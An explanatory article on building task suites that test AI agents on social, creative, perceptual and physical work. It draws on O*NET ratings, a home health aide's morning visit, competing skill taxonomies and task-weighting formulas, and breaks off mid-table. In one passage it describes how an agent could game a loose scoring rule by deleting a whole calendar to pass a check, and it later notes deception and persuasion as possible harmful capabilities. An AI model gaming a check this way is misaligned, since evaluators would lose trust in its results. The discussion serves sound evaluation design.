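# Designing task suites to evaluate AI agents on social, creative, perceptual and physical skills

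## What a task suite is and why these skills are hard to test

A task suite is a set of tasks that researchers choose together to measure one or more skills of an AI agent. Here, an agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same language model becomes one when given a web browser and told to book a train ticket, because it has to look at each page before deciding where to click. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, for which they collected 43 benchmarks (task suites published for others to use). They included a benchmark only if the agent works inside an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and alternates between observing and acting.

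Most of these suites test programming and other work at a computer. Dealing with people, producing original work, perceiving a scene and handling objects are much harder to test. Comparing them with a task that is easy to test helps show why.

### The parts of a task

Suppose an agent works in the office of a home care agency and receives the instruction "Move Mrs. Hale's Thursday visit to ten o'clock and let her know." The starting state is a calendar with that week's visits and an address book that contains two people called Hale. The permitted actions are searching the calendar and the address book, creating, moving or deleting an entry, and sending a message. The scoring rule has three conditions: the visit is at ten on Thursday, every other entry is unchanged, and exactly one message with the new time went to the right Mrs. Hale.

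The grader is whatever applies the scoring rule. Here a short program is enough. In other tasks it is a language model or a person.

A mistake in any of these parts can spoil the measurement. If the rule checks only that a visit is scheduled for ten, an agent can pass by deleting the whole calendar and adding that one entry. If the address book lists only one Hale, the task doesn't test whether the agent picks the right recipient. If the tester forgets to give agents access to the address book, they all fail regardless of skill.

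Still, this task is easy to build. The tester can restore the calendar in a second and run the task a thousand times. The calendar responds to a given click the same way every time, and the task has a right answer that a program can check. Social, creative, perceptual and physical tasks each lack at least one of these properties.

### Tasks, skills and abilities

A task is a piece of work, such as bathing a patient. A skill is something a person develops and then uses in many tasks. An aide, for example, needs active listening when bathing a patient, at breakfast and on the phone to a supervisor. *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* defines skills as "developed capacities" that help a person learn or acquire knowledge faster. An ability, such as manual dexterity, is more basic than a skill and changes less. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O*NET® Analyst Ratings of Occupational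 Abilities*, use a definition from the psychologist Edwin Fleishman and colleagues, who describe abilities as "relatively enduring attributes" of a person's capability for performing a range of different tasks.

Researchers do not all use the word "skill" in the same way. Wang and colleagues call a skill "a concrete sequence of actions performed to achieve a goal", which is closer to what others would call an activity.

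A suite can only test tasks, but the people who read the scores want to know about skills and abilities. Inferring abilities from task scores is fairly safe with humans, because their abilities are stable and a good dexterity test gives some indication of how well someone will do many kinds of handwork. It is much less clear whether AI agents have such stable traits, so testers have weaker grounds for inferring a general ability from a handful of tasks.

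### O*NET and its ratings

Testing work skills requires a list of what people do at work, and the usual source is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The Department of Labor sponsors it, and the National Center for O*NET Development builds it and updates it every quarter. Release 31.0, from August 2026, contains 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), workers and occupational experts have supplied data for 912 of the occupations.

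Most of the data come from questionnaires. As O*NET staff described the procedure to the federal Office of Management and Budget, they first sample businesses from a list of roughly 18 million, favoring those likely to employ people in the target occupations. They then pick workers at random within those businesses and ask them to rate their own jobs. This has worked for about three quarters of occupations. For the rest, where workers are few, remote or in a job too new for the employment statistics, the staff question experts such as supervisors, trainers and experienced workers. Fewer businesses and workers now respond, and the staff estimated that the share of occupations relying on experts could reach 40% by February 2027.

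Eight trained analysts, rather than workers, rate the abilities each occupation requires, using a list of 52. Burgoyne and Reeder give two reasons: analysts probably understand abstract concepts such as "flexibility of closure" better than workers do, and some workers may inflate their ratings in the hope of influencing pay. The analysts agreed closely in the latest round, which covered 78 occupations. Their ratings had a median reliability of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect consistency and the target was 0.80. Some of that agreement may be because only 20 of the occupations were new, and the analysts could consult the previous average ratings for the rest.

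Each ability gets two scores. Importance, from 1 to 5, is how much the occupation needs the ability. Level, from 0 to 7, is how advanced the ability has to be. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with the skill of speaking, which matters to lawyers and paralegals alike but which lawyers need at a higher level (70 against 54, after conversion to a common scale). The conversion to that scale, which runs from 0 to 100, is

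S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100,

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest possible ratings. An importance of 3 becomes (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) × 100 = 50. A level of 5 becomes 5 / 7 × 100, or about 71.

Analysts rate level against examples at fixed points on each scale, because a number alone would mean little. For manual dexterity, O*NET puts screwing a light bulb into a socket at 1, packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible at 4, and performing open-heart surgery at 7. Crawford, Reeder and colleagues (2021) modernized the examples for abilities and skills in *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*. They replaced listening to music while filing papers with listening to music while entering numbers into a spreadsheet, but kept the three manual dexterity examples.

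These examples rank tasks by how hard they are for human hands, so a test designer should not use them to rank difficulty for machines. A machine built to pack oranges may do it faster than any person and still be unable to change the bulb in an unfamiliar lamp. Even for human work, a review by the National Academies concluded that the scales "present problems for users of the resulting data".

### Three kinds of validity

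A suite can have clear instructions and a reliable grader and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have had this problem with tests of people for a century, and they distinguish several kinds of validity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the skill it is meant to measure. A negotiation test has low construct validity if an agent can pass it by politely giving way on every point, because the test then measures courtesy instead of negotiating skill.

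Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in a test represent the work the test is meant to cover. A home care suite made up only of record-keeping tasks would have low content validity, however realistic the records, because aides also wash, cook for and talk to their clients.

Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as job performance. To establish it, evaluators have to put agents with high and low scores to work and compare how the agents' clients fare.

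### A home health aide's morning visit

Home health aides look after people with disabilities or illnesses in their own homes, directed by nursing staff who are mostly off-site. The job makes a good test case because it needs all the hard-to-test skills and very little of what agents already practice. In January 2026, O*NET OnLine's *Home Health Aides* rated the importance of assisting and caring for others at 94 out of 100 and working with computers at 23. Of the respondents, 73% never used e-mail, half described the job as not at all automated, and 80% worked close enough to other people to nearly touch them.

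Picture one visit. The client is a woman in her eighties who lives alone and walks with a frame. She wants a bath twice a week. Her daughter, who is there when the aide arrives, wants her to have one every morning. The client has also been bored lately, and the aide has promised to think of something for her to do. There is breakfast to make and a basket of clean laundry to fold, and the aide is supposed to report anything that looks different from last time. Four tasks come out of this visit:

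| Task | Skill group | Matching work activity in O*NET | Importance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the disagreement between the client and her daughter about the bathing schedule | Social | Resolving conflicts and negotiating with others | 55 |
| Planning an activity for a client with limited mobility | Creative | Thinking creatively | 64 |
| Noticing what has changed in the room since the last visit | Perceptual | Identifying objects, actions, and events | 77 |
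| Making breakfast and folding laundry | Physical | Handling and moving objects | 75 |

The grouping is close to the one that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford used in 2013 for the bottlenecks that hold back automation. It is also somewhat artificial, because the four tasks overlap in real work. An aide notices the full pill box while putting the plates away, so a suite that tests the tasks separately loses some content validity.

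A calendar responds the same way every time an agent clicks on it, but the daughter's responses depend on what the aide says. If the aide opens by reading out the care plan, she may become more resistant. If the aide asks what worries her, she may say that her mother has started to smell, or that a neighbor made a remark. Two attempts at the task can therefore become different tasks after the second sentence. The tester could write the daughter's lines in advance, but then she would no longer react to the aide, and the test is meant to measure how the aide handles her reactions. Success is also hard to judge. The daughter may agree at nine o'clock and call the agency at noon to overturn the agreement, and a test that stops at nine would miss the reversal.

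Planning the activity involves no opponent, but it is hard to score. Sorting old photographs might be a good idea, and so might potting herbs at the kitchen table, so nobody can list all the right answers. A grader can check that the activity is safe, that the client could do it sitting down, and that the materials are in the house, but "watch television" meets all of those conditions. The grader also has to judge whether the idea is good for this client, and sensible people will disagree about that. The designer must also decide which kind of creativity to score. O*NET OnLine has separate entries for fluency of ideas, where only the number of ideas counts, and originality, where the ideas have to be unusual or clever. A language model can produce forty suggestions in a few seconds and score well on fluency even if none of them would surprise the client.

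Noticing a change in the room is hard to test in writing, even though there is a correct answer. Suppose the walking frame was beside the bed on the last visit and is now by the window, out of reach of the bed. If the tester describes both visits in text for a language model and includes the frame's position, the tester has done the noticing and the agent only has to compare two sentences. If the tester leaves the frame out, the agent has no way to find the change. The skill is picking out the one thing that matters from a scene full of things that don't, so the agent has to receive the scene as images and sounds. O*NET calls part of this skill problem sensitivity, the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, without necessarily solving it. O*NET rates its importance for aides at 69, well above manual dexterity at 47.

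Making breakfast and doing laundry require a body, and physical tests are harder to repeat than digital ones. An agent in a browser can fail ten thousand times overnight on copies of the same web page. When a robot drops an egg, somebody has to clean it up and put everything back closely enough for the next attempt to count as the same task. Eggs differ from one another, and a towel has no fixed shape, so even the starting state of a laundry basket is hard to describe, let alone reproduce. A mistake could also harm the frail person in the next room. In the O*NET survey, 44% of respondents said that a mistake in this job that was not easily corrected would usually be extremely serious, which rules out testing an agent by trial and error on clients.

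### Where agents stand in late 2026

Agents have advanced most in the skills that are easiest to test. By November 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) could use as its reference point an AI system that reasons, plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office programs through a person's own accounts. The morning visit has no comparable reference point. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks in their 43 benchmarks by occupation and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Interpersonal skills, which most jobs need, were largely absent. Two of the benchmarks were social and two were physical. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to researchers choosing, for convenience, work that is easy to specify in words and has results that are easy to verify.

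Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models judge, for every task in O*NET, whether AI could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. Their rules counted tasks as unexposed if they consist mainly of physical work or require someone to be there in person, and the AI system they assumed has no sensors or moving parts. Bathing a client therefore scores low by definition, and no agent was tested on it, so the gap should not be read as a measurement of what agents cannot do.

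## Choosing a list of skills to test

A designer who starts with whatever is easy to build will probably end up with another suite of computer tasks. The usual way to avoid this is to choose a skill taxonomy (an ordered list of skills or abilities) first, and then write tasks for every entry. The choice of list matters because designers rarely write tests for skills it leaves out.

Three published taxonomies address all four parts of the aide's morning visit, though not equally well. Two Oxford researchers made the oldest to estimate which jobs computers could take over. The other two are more recent attempts to compare AI with people, one for policy makers and one for AI researchers.

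### Three bottlenecks and nine variables

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne assumed that a machine with enough data could learn almost any task, except where engineers still faced one of three bottlenecks.

In perception and manipulation, they saw clutter and irregular objects as the obstacles. They considered homes especially hard for robots because bedrooms, unlike warehouses and supermarkets, aren't designed for large wheeled objects. A robot also has to recognize and repair its own mistakes, such as dropping something. In creative intelligence, they thought a program could easily produce endless new combinations of ideas, but somebody would have to tell it which ones were valuable, and people disagree about that. In social intelligence, the obstacles were recognizing emotions as they happen and, harder still, responding to them sensibly. Chatbots of the time could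 not pass for human even in text conversations.

To put numbers on the bottlenecks, they picked nine variables from O*NET:

| Bottleneck | Variable | Type of O*NET entry |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Ability |
| | Manual dexterity | Ability |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | Work context |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Ability |
| | Fine arts | Knowledge |
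| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Skill |
| | Negotiation | Skill |
| | Persuasion | Skill |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Work activity |

They used the level rating for eight of these. Cramped work space has no level, only a frequency.

Coelli and Borland (2019) pointed out in *Behind the headline number* that O*NET offered 246 such characteristics, and Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine. Visualization or complex problem solving might have represented creativity just as well. None of the nine measures seeing or hearing, which matters to anyone who wants to build perceptual tests. The first bottleneck has perception in its name, but its variables are two kinds of dexterity and a question about awkward positions.

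### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne then needed labeled examples to train a classifier. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each one 1 if they thought it automatable and 0 if not. They asked whether the job's tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. They labeled only occupations they felt sure about, and gave a 1 to the 37 whose tasks they thought machines could do in full.

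The classifier calculates a hidden score f for each occupation from its nine ratings and converts the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.85 gives about 0.7. The simplest way to calculate the score, f, is to multiply each rating by a fixed weight and add the results. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, which is more flexible. It assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, and that this similarity decreases as the ratings differ more. A variable can therefore matter a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another.

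To check the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random occupation labeled 1 than to a random occupation labeled 0. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for the weighted sum.

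Finally, they trained it on all 70 and calculated a probability for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations at 0.7 or more as high risk, and these employed 47% of US workers. Home health aides scored 0.39, in the middle group, and event planners scored 0.037.

The AUC of 0.894 measures how well the classifier reproduced the group's own labels in each test half. None of those labels came from observing a job being automated, so the figure doesn't show how often the forecasts are right. Suppose the group had wrongly believed that any job with a lot of persuasion in it is safe. They would have labeled all such jobs 0, the classifier would have learned the pattern from one half and reproduced it in the other, and the AUC would have been excellent. Frey and Osborne also interpret the figure narrowly. They conclude that their judgments were "systematically and consistently related" to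 the nine variables, and add that nobody can tell whether an occupation is truly automatable until somebody has automated it.

Even the consistency is a little less impressive than it looks, because one Oxford workshop informed both the labels and the choice of bottlenecks, which made some agreement likely from the start. The 70 occupations were also the clear cases, and many of the other 632 presumably were not.

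Coelli and Borland doubt the labels themselves. The group labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and interpreting the findings. The phrase about big data also excluded the work of gathering information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. The cutoff of 0.7 is arbitrary too. The share of jobs at high risk rises to 64% with a cutoff of 0.5 and falls to 31% with a cutoff of 0.9.

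Coelli and Borland's most awkward finding for a test designer is that, across all occupations, jobs that need more dexterity are predicted to be easier to automate. If dexterity were a bottleneck, those jobs would be expected to be harder to automate. Among the 70 labeled occupations, they found no clear relation either way. They got much the same result with a simpler model, so they suspect the labels more than the mathematics.

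They also compared the predictions with changes in employment between 2013 and 2018. Occupations with higher probabilities did grow more slowly, but most of the link disappeared once they accounted for whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. Personal care aides, whose job is close to that of home health aides, had a high predicted risk, but their number nearly doubled to over 2 million. This part of the critique is weaker than the rest because Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could technically do within perhaps a decade or two, not whom employers would hire.

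A decade later, Frey and Osborne revisited the three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. Their view changed most on social tasks. They argued that machines can potentially do any task people can do remotely, which left in-person meetings and lasting relationships as the remaining social bottlenecks. They thought generative AI was good at recombining existing ideas but poor at conceptual leaps, and they expected the automation of perception to stay in orderly places where mistakes have minor consequences. They also suspected that language models were already close to the limit of their abilities, which turned out to be wrong.

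The reappraisal is still useful to a designer because it separates social skills used remotely from those used in person. An event planner does much of the job by phone and e-mail, while an aide works beside the client. The 2013 ranking of those two jobs could easily be reversed under the newer reasoning.

The three headings make a decent checklist, but the nine variables are a poor specification for tests because they reflect what engineers found hard in 2013 and measure how demanding a job is for people.

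### Nine scales with five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales. Four cover language, problem solving, judging one's own thinking, and what a system knows, learns and remembers. The other five cover social interaction, creativity, vision, handling objects and controlling a whole robot. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems AI has already solved, to level 5, which covers everything a person can do in that area. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs reliably.

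Those five bear directly on the morning visit:

| Scale | Main dimensions | Example at level 2 | Example at level 4 | Rating, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | Embodiment, social memory, identity; communication, affective skills, perception, problem solving | Recognizing individuals | Deciding when to interrupt a group | 2 |
| Creativity | Value, novelty, surprise; at higher levels intention, self-assessment, adaptability | A portrait of a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters | A wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate | Up to 3 |
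| Vision | Range of objects and scenes, robustness to changing conditions, range of tasks, learning from feedback | Detecting faces | Tracking and checking things for a kitchen robot | 3 |
| Manipulation | Movements, objects, surroundings, constraints such as time | Putting toy blocks into a container | Unloading a dishwasher | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | Complexity and vagueness of the task, social interaction, ethics, complexity and uncertainty of the surroundings | Transporting medical supplies | Cooking with whatever ingredients there are | 2 |

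Level 5 of the manipulation scale includes helping a person dress. Level 5 of the robotic intelligence scale includes home assistance for people with disabilities, which is nearly all of the aide's job.

The social scale, the most unusual of the five, has seven dimensions. The first three describe the circumstances of an interaction: whether the system has a body, how much it remembers of earlier meetings, and whether it has an identity of its own. The other four describe skill. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both got a 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory, but it had no body or sense of identity and was weak at social perception. AIBO has a body and a rudimentary identity, but it was worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. Because such different systems can get the same score, a suite built on this scale ought to report the dimensions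 separately. A designer who uses the scale also accepts that a body is part of social skill, so an agent that only writes text cannot reach level 5, however well it handles people.

The lower levels of the creativity scale concern the product, which a grader can examine. The upper levels add the process behind it, including whether the system intended the result, and it is hard to see how a task could score that. The rating is also doubtful. The OECD chapter credits recent generative models with surprising output and cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program known for unexpected strategies, but a few lines later it says that most generative systems struggle to surprise anyone.

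The evidence is better for vision. The OECD's experts sampled 120 computer vision applications and rated half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also judged 32 component abilities, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. The evidence for manipulation was 11 benchmark tasks, and the author found no benchmark that comprehensively covers level 4 or 5.

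Experts used their own judgment where tests were missing, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. They finalized the ratings in November 2024, so the ratings describe GPT-4o and the robots of that time and are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. The table shows the original ratings, so a designer should look for newer ones before quoting these. The level descriptions should last longer because human abilities change slowly. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* already builds on them by comparing the nine scales with what occupations require.

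### Ten cognitive faculties

Google DeepMind's list comes from psychology and neuroscience. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* to offer a way to tell how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they discuss in terms of matching the full range of human cognitive abilities. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

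For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues propose private tasks that isolate it as far as possible. A broad sample of adults would attempt the same tasks, and the resulting profile would show what share of them the system outperforms on each faculty. Many of the tasks don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public hackathon to build the missing evaluations.

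Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into three parts. Social perception is reading faces, voices and body language. Theory of mind is reasoning about what other people believe, want, feel and intend. Social skills are the ability to act on social norms and expectations, and they include cooperation on shared goals, negotiation over conflicting goals, deception and persuasion. The paper notes that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, so a designer who follows the list has to decide whether to reward an agent for being good at them.

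Resolving the quarrel over the bathing schedule takes all three parts. The aide has to hear the irritation in the daughter's voice, work out that a neighbor's remark is behind it, and find a schedule that both women accept. A designer could write a separate test for each part. But because social cognition is a composite, an agent may also fail for reasons that aren't social. If it forgets that the client agreed to two baths a week, poor memory makes it fail at the negotiation.

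This list omits some aspects of social skill that appear in the other two. It does not include having a body and an identity, which count on the OECD scale, and it has no counterpart to assisting and caring for others, one of the nine variables from 2013.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave creativity off their list. They argue that the quality of a new idea is subjective and depends on the field, and that novelty and quality may simply be features of intelligent behavior in general. They would instead test some of the ingredients of creativity, such as cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking), knowledge of the world and problem solving. They cover physical skills only briefly, defining motor control in one line and mentioning touch, smell and temperature as useful for cooking without going into detail. This brevity is reasonable in a list of cognitive faculties,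 but it makes the list a weak basis for physical tests.

### Abilities or work activities

The nine variables from 2013 include both abilities and work activities, which make quite different test specifications. Manual dexterity is an ability, while assisting and caring for others is a work activity, something people do on the job that draws on many abilities at once. The OECD and DeepMind lists consist mostly of abilities, but the importance scores for the aide's four tasks came from O*NET's list of activities.

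The OECD gives two reasons for preferring abilities, which it calls capabilities, to tasks. An economy contains thousands of tasks but only a few basic capabilities, so a list of capabilities is shorter and easier to understand. A single task usually needs several capabilities, and a new technology may improve one without changing the others. Testing abilities separately also helps test designers, because a test of one ability can be short and repeatable, psychologists have often already given people a similar test, and a low score points to a particular weakness.

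The drawback is that work usually requires several abilities at once. An agent might be good at recognizing objects, remembering positions and planning, and still not notice the walking frame while clearing the table. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet shown how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance on practical tasks.

A list of activities leads to tasks whose results an employer would recognize. For example, if an agent has to help a client and her daughter agree on a schedule, an evaluator can check whether they agreed. It is much harder to tell why an agent failed, or whether one that succeeded could also help a client and her son settle a quarrel about money.

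The two kinds of test can also give different results when both work properly. Suppose the agency fits the walking frame with a sensor that sends an alert whenever the frame is out of reach of the bed. The system now does that part of the aide's job without seeing the room, so it would pass a test of the activity but fail a test of the ability. Engineers often get around a missing ability in this way. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Electric light made their ladders unnecessary, so nobody built a robot to carry one from lamp to lamp.

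For a suite meant to represent a job, it seems best to choose tasks from the job's activities and then label each task with the abilities it requires. Designers can add a few tests of single abilities where failures are hard to explain. Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend using cognitive tests to explain failures and trials of the whole workflow to decide whether to deploy a system.

### The morning visit under each taxonomy

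Sorting the four tasks brings out the differences:

| Task | Three bottlenecks (2013) | OECD scales | DeepMind faculties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the bathing schedule | Social intelligence: negotiation, persuasion, social perceptiveness | Social interaction; problem solving | Social cognition |
| Planning an activity | Creative intelligence: originality | Creativity | No single faculty: executive functions, memory (world knowledge), problem solving |
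| Noticing what has changed | Perception and manipulation, but no variable for it | Vision; knowledge, learning and memory | Perception, memory, attention |
| Making breakfast and folding laundry | Perception and manipulation: finger and manual dexterity | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | Generation (motor control); executive functions (planning) |

Judging by the OECD's examples, all four tasks belong at around level 4, above every rating from November 2024. A suite could check this prediction on current agents.

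The bathing schedule counts as a social task on each list, but the lists would lead to different tests. A written conversation is enough to test negotiation as DeepMind defines it, but it would miss most of what the OECD scale adds, such as gestures and a history with the family.

The OECD scale and DeepMind's list differ most on planning the activity. Under the OECD scale, a grader judges whether the plan is valuable, new and right for this client. Under DeepMind's list, the agent takes separate tests of flexibility, knowledge and problem solving, and nobody looks at a plan. An agent could do well on all of those tests and still suggest potting herbs to a woman who has always hated gardening.

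DeepMind's list is the most helpful for testing whether an agent notices a change. The bottlenecks offer no variable to work from, and the OECD's vision scale mainly concerns interpreting the scene in front of the camera, whereas the aide has to compare that scene with a room she saw days ago. Burnell and colleagues list memory for where things were and "stimulus-driven attention," which is attention that a change in the surroundings attracts by itself. The second matters because nobody tells the aide to check the walking frame, so a task that opens with "find what has changed" would not test whether an agent notices the change unprompted.

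The 2013 list would group making breakfast with doing laundry, since both need hands, but the OECD scales separate them. Folding a towel is mostly a manipulation problem, while making breakfast also requires deciding what to cook from what is in the fridge, which the scales class as robotic intelligence. A designer using DeepMind's list could test the planning of breakfast in some detail, but would have only one line of guidance on physical handling, such as picking up an egg.

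## Choosing tasks that reflect the work people do

A taxonomy lists the skills to test, but the designer still has to decide how many tasks to give each skill and what work to base them on. Designers who rely on instinct tend to draw on their own work. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier benchmarks whose builders had looked through their own computer activity for ideas, which skewed the tasks toward what matters to computer scientists.

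Designers have instead chosen tasks by measuring how many people do a job, what those people earn, how long an activity takes, or how much people want someone else to do it. The choice of measure matters a good deal for jobs such as home health aide, which employ many people at low pay.

### From a skill to a piece of work

O*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for home health aides and rates most of them for importance. Keeping records of the patient's condition gets 87 out of 100, bathing patients 82, laundry and cleaning 79, entertaining or reading to patients 77, and preparing meals 76. A designer can decide how many tasks each skill group should have, then look for highly rated O*NET tasks that require those skills and give each one a starting state and a scoring rule. For example, entertaining patients becomes planning an activity for a client who can't walk far.

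None of the 17 statements covers family quarrels, such as the disagreement over the bathing schedule in the morning visit. The closest is giving patients and families emotional support (73), so the disagreement has to come from O*NET's broader list of work activities. Two recent additions, feeding patients and helping them use the toilet, have no rating yet. A designer who weights tasks by their ratings has to estimate these two, or the suite will leave out two of the most intimate parts of the job.

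### Weighting skills by employment

To decide how many tasks each skill group gets, a designer can add up its importance across occupations and count each occupation by its number of workers:

W(s) = Σ E(o) × I(o, s).

Here W(s) is the weight of skill s, E(o) is the number of people in occupation o, and I(o, s) is the importance of the skill in that occupation. The sum runs over all occupations the suite should represent.

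Take a suite of 100 tasks for three jobs: home health aides, electricians and event planners. One O*NET rating stands for each skill group:

| | Home health aides | Electricians | Event planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 4,300,000 | 757,220 | 142,860 |
| Mean annual wage | $34,990 | $65,360 | $66,520 |
| Social: social perceptiveness | 63 | 47 | 72 |
| Creative: originality | 44 | 47 | 66 |
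| Perceptual: near vision | 63 | 75 | 66 |
| Physical: manual dexterity | 47 | 56 | 25 |

The May 2025 employment figures and the planners' wage come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The aides' wage comes from Becker's Hospital Review and is about a year older. For electricians, the table uses the mean wage of all construction and extraction workers. The electricians' ratings come from O*NET OnLine's *Electricians*. The planners' ratings come from copies of O*NET data on Resumeship, a résumé site, and in O*NET Career Intelligence's *Meeting, Convention, and Event Planners*. The planners' dexterity rating of 25 is a guess, but any value from 0 to 50 would move at most one task.

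The employment and wage figures cover home health and personal care aides together, but the ratings cover only home health aides. The ratings also date from 2014, according to My Next Move's *Data sources for Home Health Aides*.

The social weight is

4,300,000 × 63 + 757,220 × 47 + 142,860 × 72 ≈ 316.8 million.

The same calculation for the other groups brings the total to 1,136.2 million, so social skills get 316.8 / 1,136.2, or 27.9%, of the tasks. The last two columns repeat the calculation with wages included:

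| Skill group | Weight (millions) | Share | Tasks | Share with wages | Tasks with wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 316.8 | 27.9% | 28 | 27.2% | 27 |
| Creative | 234.2 | 20.6% | 20 | 20.8% | 21 |
| Perceptual | 337.1 | 29.7% | 30 | 30.1% | 30 |
| Physical | 248.1 | 21.8% | 22 | 21.9% | 22 |

Ordinary rounding of the employment shares would give 101 tasks, so the creative group, which gained most from rounding, loses one.

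The tasks are divided fairly evenly among the groups, partly because nearly all the ratings are between 44 and 75. A suite for electricians alone would still have 21 social tasks. The result depends more on which rating represents each group. O*NET rates negotiation at 47 for aides and 31 for electricians. If negotiation replaced social perceptiveness, the social group would drop from 28 tasks to about 22, whatever event planners' negotiation rating is. A designer should try several ratings for each group before relying on the task counts.

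### What wages do to care work

To include wages, the designer also multiplies by each occupation's mean wage, P(o):

W(s) = Σ E(o) × P(o) × I(o, s).

One event planner now counts for almost as much as two aides, but this hardly changes how the tasks are divided among the skill groups. One task moves from the social group to the creative group, partly because of rounding.

The larger change is in how many tasks come from each job. If each job supplies tasks in proportion to its share of the total weight, weighting by employment gives 82 tasks from aides, 15 from electricians and 3 from event planners. Weighting by wages gives 71, 24 and 5. If a designer published only the division by skill, readers would not see that care work had lost 11 tasks.

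Wages reflect what employers and insurers pay as well as how much the client needs the work, and they can change while the work stays the same. According to PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), home care workers earned $13.07 an hour in 2014 and $16.77 in 2024, both in 2024 dollars. A suite that weighted tasks by wage would have treated an hour of bathing and dressing clients as 28% more important in 2024 than in 2014.

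Wages probably have a larger effect than the example shows. The annual wage is based on a full-time year of 2,080 hours, but 43% of the home health aides in O*NET's survey worked less than 40 hours a week. Using the aides' actual pay would shrink their share further.

Employment weights also miss a lot of care work because the employment survey leaves out the self-employed, people who work for private households, and unpaid family members. If the client's daughter bathes her mother on days when no aide comes, her work gets no weight under either formula.

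Wages are a reasonable weight for estimating how much of the country's payroll AI could affect, but a poor guide to which skills people depend on. For a suite that should stay relevant for some years, projected employment may be a better weight than current employment. It would give more weight to care work, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034.

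### Splitting jobs into physical actions

RoboWorld, a suite of simulated physical tasks from October 2026, used both wages and time to select tasks. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) wanted to know which simulations would be useful for the most valuable physical work. They started from US economic data, as did GDPval, an earlier suite of economically valuable tasks.

They estimated each occupation's value as its employment times its mean wage, scaled it to the national accounts, and divided it among the occupation's tasks according to O*NET's ratings of importance and frequency. This gave a dollar value to each of 18,796 task statements.

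A language model then estimated how much of each task is physical and split that part into atomic actions. An atomic action makes one physical change, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt or filling a container with liquid. The weight of an action a is

W(a) = Σ W(t) × P(t) × R(a | t),

where W(t) is the value of task t, P(t) is the fraction of it that is physical, and R(a | t) is the action's share of the physical part. Suppose that aides' laundry and cleaning is worth $10 billion a year, that 90% of it is physical, and that folding makes up a fifth of the physical part. Folding then gets 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 = $1.8 billion from this task, plus whatever it gets from hotel laundries and clothing stores. The shares within a task always add up to 1, so splitting the laundry into more actions does not make it more valuable.

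Next, Aggarwal and Welleck grouped actions that a single adjustable simulation could reproduce. Within a group, the change in state, the order of contacts, the part of the robot doing the work, the kind of material and the condition for being finished all had to stay the same when other objects were substituted, so a shared verb was not enough. The group "tighten" contains 529 actions, including tightening bolts with a wrench, driving screws, threading spark plugs and tensioning straps. For each group, they listed what the robot must be able to do, such as limiting torque, and what physics the simulation must reproduce, such as friction in a screw thread.

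An optimization program then chose 120 groups. It counted an action only if the chosen simulations together supplied everything the action required. Picking by value alone would have left out small occupations and unusual materials, so the selection went in tiers:

| Tier | Aim | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Economic core | Add the most economic value | 20 |
| Healthcare, education, protective services, transportation | Improve the worst-served domain | 20 |
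| Engineering, computing, science | Improve the worst-served domain | 20 |
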